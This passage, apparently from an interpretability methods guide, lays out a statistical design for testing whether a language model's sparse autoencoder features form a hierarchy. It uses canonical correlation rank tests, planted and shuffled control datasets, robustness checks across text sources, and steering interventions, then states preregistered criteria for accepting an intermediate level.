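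2. **Collect the data.** Record the features' values, before the autoencoder sets any to zero, at the 200th token of 20,000 new documents. Use another 20,000 for the upper levels. Repeat both steps with new documents until there are ten complete datasets. Together with the first step, this takes 420,000 documents and 84 million tokens, not much more than the 50 million that Song and colleagues used.

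3. **State the smallest effect that matters.** Suppose that two latent parents with a correlation of 0.9 should count as different, and that each feature has a correlation of 0.6 with its parent. The second canonical correlation for two features with different parents is then about 0.10, so ρ* = 0.1. Keeping 95% of true sibling pairs, with at most a 5% chance of any false merge among 435 pairs, takes about 68/ρ*², or 6,800 documents. Using 20,000 leaves some room for heavy tails.

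4. **Find the clusters.** Test each pair against the other 28 features, which gives 27 degrees of freedom. Accept the pair as siblings if T for rank 1 is below 132. If the second canonical correlation were 0.1 or more, this would happen at most 0.011% of the time, which is 5% divided by 435. True siblings have an average T of about 27, so they still usually pass if slight curves or overlaps raise their second canonical correlation to 0.06. The pair must also clearly *fail* a test of rank 0, because unrelated features would otherwise pass as siblings.

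5. **Test the upper levels on new documents.** Average the features in each cluster, after reversing any that have a negative correlation with the rest. Six clusters give 15 sets of four, and each set can form two pairs in three ways. Accept an intermediate level only if one pairing has a second canonical correlation clearly below 0.1 and the other two are clearly above it. If all three are below, the clusters need no level between them and a common parent. For clusters of five, this can distinguish latent variables that correlate at 0.5 from ones that correlate at 0.3, but not 0.35 from 0.3.

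With 20,000 documents, the sampling error of a canonical correlation is only about 0.007, so chance is unlikely to cause most of the mistakes at the upper levels. Curved relations, overlapping directions and missed common causes are more likely sources, and collecting more documents wouldn't reduce the errors they produce. The remaining steps test for these errors.

6. **Plant a known hierarchy.** Add four artificial families of three features each to the real data, with noise taken from real features. Let their latent parents correlate at 0.5 within two pairs and at 0.3 otherwise. The second canonical correlation for a wrong pairing is then about 0.15, so a search that works on these data should find the right one. Repeat this 100 times.

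7. **Shuffle the data.** First, shuffle each feature separately across documents. The search should now find nothing, whereas a search without the test of rank 0 would usually put all 30 features into one cluster. Next, keep each cluster together but shuffle the clusters relative to one another. This preserves the bottom level and removes everything above it. Finally, add one new random variable to all the features in these shuffled data, scaled to each feature's correlation with its cluster. The six clusters now have a single common parent, so any intermediate level that the search finds is false. Create 100 datasets of this last kind.

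8. **Repeat the search.** Compare the ten datasets, then leave out one source of text at a time, such as court rulings or web forums. Also repeat the analysis with on/off values, using a cutoff calibrated for them. A level that depends on one source may reflect which documents are in the collection.

9. **Intervene.** Suppose the search proposes a parent P above two clusters of five features. In an earlier layer, find the direction that best predicts the average of all ten, and the directions that best predict each cluster alone. Add a multiple of one direction at a time to the activations for new texts, run the remaining layers, and measure all 30 features. The direction for P should move both clusters, and the direction for one cluster should leave the other nearly unchanged. Random directions of the same length provide a comparison.

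### When to trust the upper levels

The researcher should set the requirements before seeing the results. For an intermediate level in this study, reasonable ones would be:

- The search finds a false intermediate level in at most one of the 100 shuffled datasets with a single common parent. One in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.
- It recovers the planted pairing in at least 95 of 100 attempts.
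- The same intermediate level appears in at least nine of the ten real datasets, and it remains when any one source of text is missing.
- Moving P changes the features in both clusters in the predicted directions, by clearly more than random directions do. Moving one cluster's own direction has little effect on the other.

A level that meets all four would be good evidence that the model uses a shared variable for those two clusters. If only the intervention fails, the level may still describe which properties tend to occur together in the documents, without corresponding to anything the model computes. The intervention could also fail because the regression found the wrong direction, so it is worth trying other earlier layers before giving up on P. If the search can't recover the planted pairing, the researcher shouldn't interpret the upper levels, even if they look the same in all ten datasets.
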